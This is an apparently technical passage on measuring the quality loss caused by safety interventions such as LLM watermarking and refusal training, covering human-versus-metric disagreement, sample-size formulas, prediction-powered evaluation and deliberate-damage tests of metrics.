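*New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* (Singh and Zou, 2023) seems to contradict these results. Llama 2 7B continued about 1,000 passages with and without a watermark, and GPT-3.5 chose the better continuation. With a green-list watermark at a strength of 4, GPT-3.5 chose the unwatermarked text 67.4% of the time and the watermarked text 25.5% of the time. It gave watermarked text lower scores for coherence and depth but usually rated accuracy as equal. At a strength of 2, it found little difference.

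In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), people had already compared text with this type of watermark at the same settings, and they preferred the unwatermarked answer in 109 of 177 ratings, or 62%. The GPT-3.5 judge also preferred unwatermarked answers, in 73% of comparisons excluding ties. The judge may have exaggerated the difference, but the human study used other prompts and included only pairs of similar length. The apparent conflict with Google's results therefore comes mainly from the choice of watermark, not from a disagreement between people and judges. According to *WaterBench* (2023), a green-list watermark at a strength of 10 cut Llama 2's scores on several groups of tasks by about half.

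Singh and Zou's other result is harder to explain. GPT-3.5 also preferred unwatermarked text, by 67.5% to 25.3%, over text with a kind of watermark that should leave the average probabilities unchanged. One possible reason is that this guarantee holds on average over keys, while the experiment used a single key. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) shows that the guarantee can fail across many responses when keys repeat. A small classifier could also tell the two kinds of text apart more than 80% of the time, so they differed systematically, but that difference isn't necessarily a loss of quality. Singh and Zou had no human raters, so their finding could reflect either real damage to the text or a bias in GPT-3.5.

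People can also miss a change they are looking for. The watermark in *PostMark* (2024) inserts chosen words into finished text. Raters who knew that some texts contained inserted words found only 3% of those words. The words were therefore hard to notice, but some could still have made a sentence less precise.

### When a disagreement counts against the metric or the rater

When human raters and an automatic metric disagree, the disagreement counts against the metric if an ordinary reader can see the damage. The raters should also agree reasonably well with each other, have rated enough texts to detect a loss of that size, and not know which version of the model wrote each text. Repetitive loops with excellent perplexity meet these conditions, because readers need no expertise to see that the text is broken. So do refusals that a multiple-choice benchmark misses.

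When a metric shows a capability loss but human raters find none, the ratings are evidence against the metric only if the same raters have also given lower scores to text from a slightly weaker model. Otherwise, the loss may be real but too small for them to notice.

When raters disagree with a metric and a more careful check supports the metric, the disagreement is evidence against the raters. Running a program can show that it crashes even if every rater liked it, and redoing the arithmetic can show that a convincing answer is wrong. For medical or legal answers, the check may have to come from a specialist with time to look things up. Researchers should be especially suspicious of ratings when the intervention has changed the model's tone, because how cautious or confident an answer sounds affects how many errors raters report.

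Some disagreements fit neither description, such as when a judge reports less depth in text that readers find equally good. Clark and colleagues recommend testing whether text is useful instead of asking for a general impression. Researchers could give people a task, such as repairing a bicycle, with instructions from either the original or the modified model, and compare how many succeed. This would detect missing steps that a reader might overlook, and it wouldn't penalise a change of style that didn't affect the repair.

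## Measuring a small cost with few human ratings

People can detect many kinds of damage that automatic scores miss, but measuring a small loss takes a lot of ratings. A biased metric can reduce the number of ratings needed if researchers use it to make the human estimate more precise rather than to replace it.

### How many ratings a small loss requires

Suppose people rate answers from 0 to 1, and a safety intervention lowers the average rating by 0.05. For each prompt, people rate the original model's answer and the modified model's answer, and researchers subtract one rating from the other. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the number of prompts to rate is

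$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.5^2}{0.05^2}\approx 785,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the loss. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the loss (its power). Because the formula squares the loss, a loss of 0.025 would take about 3,140 prompts.

Showing that there is no meaningful loss requires an equivalence test, which needs its own sample-size calculation and, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* points out, a margin declared in advance. Ruling out a loss of 0.05 with a one-sided test at 5% significance and 80% power takes about 620 prompts if the true loss is zero, and about 2,470 if it is 0.025. A study that rates 100 prompts and finds no significant difference rules out very little, because its 95% confidence interval extends about 0.1 in each direction.

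These numbers would usually be higher if people rated the two models on different prompts. A hard prompt tends to lower both ratings, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect.

The same principle helps with benchmarks whose answers a program can check. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests for damage using only the questions that one version of a model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the modified version is no worse, each version should be right on about half of these questions. Suppose each version gets about half of the whole benchmark right, and exactly one version is right on 10% of the questions. Detecting a one-point drop with a one-sided test then takes about 6,200 questions, compared with 31,000 if researchers treat the two scores as independent.

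In one experiment by Kübler and colleagues, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points, and the test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. They also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They removed almost half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept most of the flips.

### Correcting a metric with a small rated sample

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi adapt prediction-powered evaluation to comparing two models on answers that need human judgment. Researchers run a metric on both models' answers to many prompts, and people rate the answers to a small random sample of other prompts from the same source.

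Suppose the metric gives an average loss of 0.020 on 10,000 unrated prompts. On 500 rated prompts, human ratings give an average loss of 0.060 and the metric gives 0.030, so the metric understates the loss there by 0.030. Adding this gap to the metric's result on the unrated prompts gives an estimate of 0.050.

This is lower than the 0.060 from the human ratings because the loss measured by the metric was larger on the rated prompts than on the others. The rated sample probably contained, by chance, too many prompts on which the modified model did badly, and the metric makes it possible to detect and correct for this.

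In symbols, let $H_j$ be the human difference on prompt $j$ and $M_j$ the metric's difference, both calculated as original minus modified. With $n$ rated and $N$ unrated prompts, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{unrated}}M_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rated}}\left(H_j-\lambda M_j\right).$$

The metric's weight, $\lambda$, was 1 in the example. When $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings.

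The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. If the true average differences are $\mu_H$ for people and $\mu_M$ for the metric, the expected values of the formula's two parts are $\lambda\mu_M$ and $\mu_H-\lambda\mu_M$. Their sum is $\mu_H$, the loss that people would report if they rated every prompt. The metric's differential error cancels because it is added in the first part and subtracted in the second. The estimate stays unbiased even if developers tuned the intervention on the metric, although such tuning will probably reduce the number of ratings saved by using the metric.

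### Why the saving is the squared correlation

When unrated prompts far outnumber rated ones, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second part of the formula. The best $\lambda$ is then the slope of the line that best predicts human differences from metric differences. If the two have a correlation of $\rho$, the line explains a fraction $\rho^2$ of the variance in the human differences, and only the remaining $1-\rho^2$ contributes to the uncertainty. The number of ratings needed is proportional to this remaining variance, so using the metric reduces that number by a fraction $\rho^2$.

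A correlation of 0.6 saves 36%, which reduces the 785 rated prompts to about 500. With a limited number of unrated prompts, the saving is

$$\frac{N}{n+N}\,\rho^2.$$

The example would need about 516 rated prompts with 10,000 unrated prompts, and about 660 with only 500 unrated prompts. With no unrated prompts, the metric doesn't reduce the number of rated prompts needed.

The sign of the correlation doesn't matter. A metric that consistently gave higher scores to worse answers would still be useful, because $\lambda$ would be negative.

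### Results on six translation datasets

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets from the WMT translation competitions, each with human ratings of 11 to 17 systems. They treated the full set of ratings as the truth, repeatedly drew small samples from it, and compared the estimates from those samples with the result from the full set.

Metrics were unreliable on their own. The 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA, an LLM-judge metric, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with human ratings raised this to close to 95%, with narrower intervals than human ratings alone gave. On Czech–Ukrainian translation, the learned metric MetricX detected some real differences less often with 880 segments than people did with 80.

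The savings were modest, however. The table shows the average saving across pairs of systems when unrated prompts are plentiful, and what it would mean for the example with 785 rated prompts:

| Dataset | Best metric | Ratings saved (%) | Rated prompts instead of 785 | Ratings saved by BLEU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5 | 663 | 1.3 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5 | 679 | 1.4 |
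| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3 | 712 | 0.5 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6 | 639 | 0.3 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1 | 706 | 1.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4 | 688 | 4.3 |

Even the largest saving corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, so the 0.6 in the example is optimistic. Averaged over all metrics and pairs of systems, the correlations were between 0.17 and 0.25 in size. The same metrics correlated better with the ratings of individual translations, at 0.27 to 0.43. Part of that higher correlation can come from detecting which source texts are difficult, which doesn't help to compare two systems that translate the same text.

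A metric that ranks whole systems well may therefore save few ratings. On Czech–Ukrainian, MetricX-24 saved the most ratings but ranked only 11th of 25 metrics by soft pairwise accuracy. To save ratings, a researcher needs a metric that predicts which prompts the modified model got worse on.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) tested an earlier version of this idea in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, with similar results. It reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13% on summarization and question answering. They show that noisy ratings limit the saving, however good the metric is. For the overall quality of summaries, disagreement among raters contributed as much variance as real differences in quality. Even a perfect metric would therefore correlate with the ratings at only about 0.71, and would save half of the ratings.

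All these results come from older metrics and from tasks other than safety. Nobody has reported the saving in human ratings for a model and its steered or safety-trained copy. The correlation could be higher if the intervention leaves most answers unchanged and clearly ruins a few, because human ratings and metric scores would then drop on the same prompts. If it makes every answer slightly worse, the correlation could be close to zero.

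### What the method assumes

The rated prompts must be a random sample of the prompts that researchers want to draw conclusions about. If people rate only short answers because they are quicker to read, the correction applies only to short answers, and the metric may have a different error on long ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these methods also assumes that researchers choose what to rate without looking at earlier ratings. Newer versions allow researchers to use earlier ratings when choosing what to rate next, but they need different formulas.

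Very small samples cause another problem, because researchers must estimate $\lambda$ and the variances from the same few ratings. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 rated prompts and no true difference, the standard test produced false positives in 7% to 12% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, like the one used in soft pairwise accuracy, stayed close to 5%.

Trying many metrics and keeping the one with the narrowest interval would also make the result look more certain than it is. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate set of ratings to choose the metric.

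### Testing a metric with known damage

Researchers can also damage text on purpose and check whether a metric's score falls. This requires few human ratings because the researchers already know which version is worse.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, took good human-written text, added one kind of error at a time and increased the amount. A metric passed if its score kept falling. Most metrics passed most tests, but some of the failures would matter for safety interventions:

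- **Missing endings.** Versions of BERTScore and ROUGE failed to fall consistently as He and colleagues cut more off the end of summaries. The remaining text matched the references more closely, which made up for the missing content. These metrics could therefore miss an intervention that made a model stop too early.
- **Errors at the start.** MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. Replacing ten tokens with random ones lowered the score of its default version by 99.4% at the end of the texts but by only 1.3% at the start, where a safety-trained model often puts its warnings.
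- **Favouring related models.** The smallest GPT-2 model gave a lower perplexity to text from its own fine-tuned copy than to text from larger GPT-2 models. An intervention that moved a model's style away from the scoring model's could look like a loss of fluency.

A metric can pass such tests and still be inaccurate. BLEU passed every translation test, although it agrees with human ratings less well than some metrics that failed.

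Ryan and colleagues, whose AutoMetrics system builds metrics from about 80 human ratings, also test whether a metric ignores harmless changes. They have a language model devise ways to make outputs worse, and they use a fixed set of edits, such as rephrasing and synonyms, that should preserve quality. With scores normalised to a common scale,

$$\text{Sensitivity}=\text{share of outputs for which } s_{\text{worse}}<s_{\text{original}},$$

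$$\text{Stability}=1-\text{average of } \left|s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{same quality}}\right|.$$

A metric needs both, since one that gives every text the same score has perfect stability and no sensitivity.

The metrics' sensitivity to deliberate damage was between 81.0% and 97.8% on three tasks: simplifying sentences, answering chatbot requests and planning travel. On the same tasks, Kendall's tau between the metrics and human ratings was at most 0.37. The metrics apparently detect deliberate damage much more easily than ordinary differences between outputs.

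Studies of capability costs should report the average change in score, with its sign, as well as sensitivity and stability. Sensitivity counts a tiny drop the same as a large one, and stability ignores direction. For example, stability is 0.9 if rephrasing raises half of the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1, which leaves the average unchanged. It is also 0.9 if rephrasing lowers every score by 0.1, which makes a harmless change of style look like a loss of 0.1.

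### Choosing damage that resembles the intervention's

A metric's response to one kind of damage is of little use in predicting its response to another. The metrics that failed to detect missing endings in summaries did detect them in single-sentence translations, probably because the reference translations were nearly identical to the text being tested. He et al. acknowledge that their artificial errors don't cover real ones well.

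Suppose deleting random words lowers human ratings by 0.10 and a metric by 0.05. A researcher might then count each point lost on the metric as two points of human rating. But if the intervention makes the model leave out useful steps, human ratings may fall by 0.10 while the metric falls by only 0.01. The conversion would then estimate the loss as 0.02, a fifth of its true size.

To test refusal training better, researchers could replace a known share of good answers with refusals, or remove one or two steps from each answer. For unlearning, they could compare models trained with and without some harmless facts closely related to the dangerous ones. For activation steering, they could apply steering itself at several strengths close to the one developers would use, and have people rate the results. The strengths should be close because mild and strong steering do different kinds of damage.

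Researchers can also substitute a model that is weaker overall, such as a smaller one from the same family or a copy saved earlier in training. Including the weaker model's answers in the human study also tests whether raters can detect the difference. Welbl and colleagues did not include this control in their ratings.

A test also needs a control in which the model is undamaged. Kübler and colleagues used changes that provably preserve a model's behaviour apart from rounding errors. These changes still flipped some answers, but the test correctly detected no loss. For open-ended answers, the control can be a second run of the original model.

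### Costs and objections

Prediction-powered evaluation is more worthwhile when each rating takes more money or time. Chaganty and colleagues paid about $0.15 per summary in 2018. At that price, rating both answers to 785 prompts costs about $236, so even a 36% reduction in ratings saves only $85. But if a doctor needs ten minutes per answer, the same study takes about 260 hours, and a reduction of 10% to 19% saves 26 to 50 hours.

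Less noisy ratings can also reduce the number needed. Chaganty and colleagues had workers correct each summary and measured how much they changed it, which cut the noise from raters to about a third. If a given loss is as large relative to the spread in quality on this measure as on an ordinary rating scale, the method needs about a third fewer ratings, but each costs $0.40, nearly three times as much.

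A more serious objection is that the ratings may be biased. The method estimates what the raters would report on average, so if they overlook half of the factual errors, its estimate will be precise but wrong. But the formula works with any inexpensive score in place of the metric, including ordinary human ratings. Crowd workers could rate thousands of answers and specialists could check a random few hundred of them, which would correct the crowd workers' bias just as it would a metric's.

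More ratings also can't show whether a result would hold if developers repeated the intervention. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* compared two methods that use a sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Changing that sample was enough to reverse which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Safety training may vary in a similar way with its random seed and examples, so a claim about a training method needs evidence from several trained models.

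Random sampling is also inefficient at finding damage confined to rare prompts. Suppose an intervention ruins the answers to one prompt in 1,000. A random sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of including none of these prompts. Even if the ruined answers' ratings fall from 1 to 0, the average rating falls by only 0.001, and detecting that drop would take nearly two million rated prompts under the assumptions of the first example.

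If researchers suspect which prompts are affected, such as medical questions that mention an overdose, they can have people rate the answers to a few dozen of them and report the result separately. For an overall average, they would weight each group of prompts by its share of real requests. If they don't know where to look, they can run a refusal detector or another automatic score on all the unrated prompts and have people read the answers whose scores changed most. About ten answers in 10,000 would be ruined, and this method could find them if the score responds to that kind of damage.
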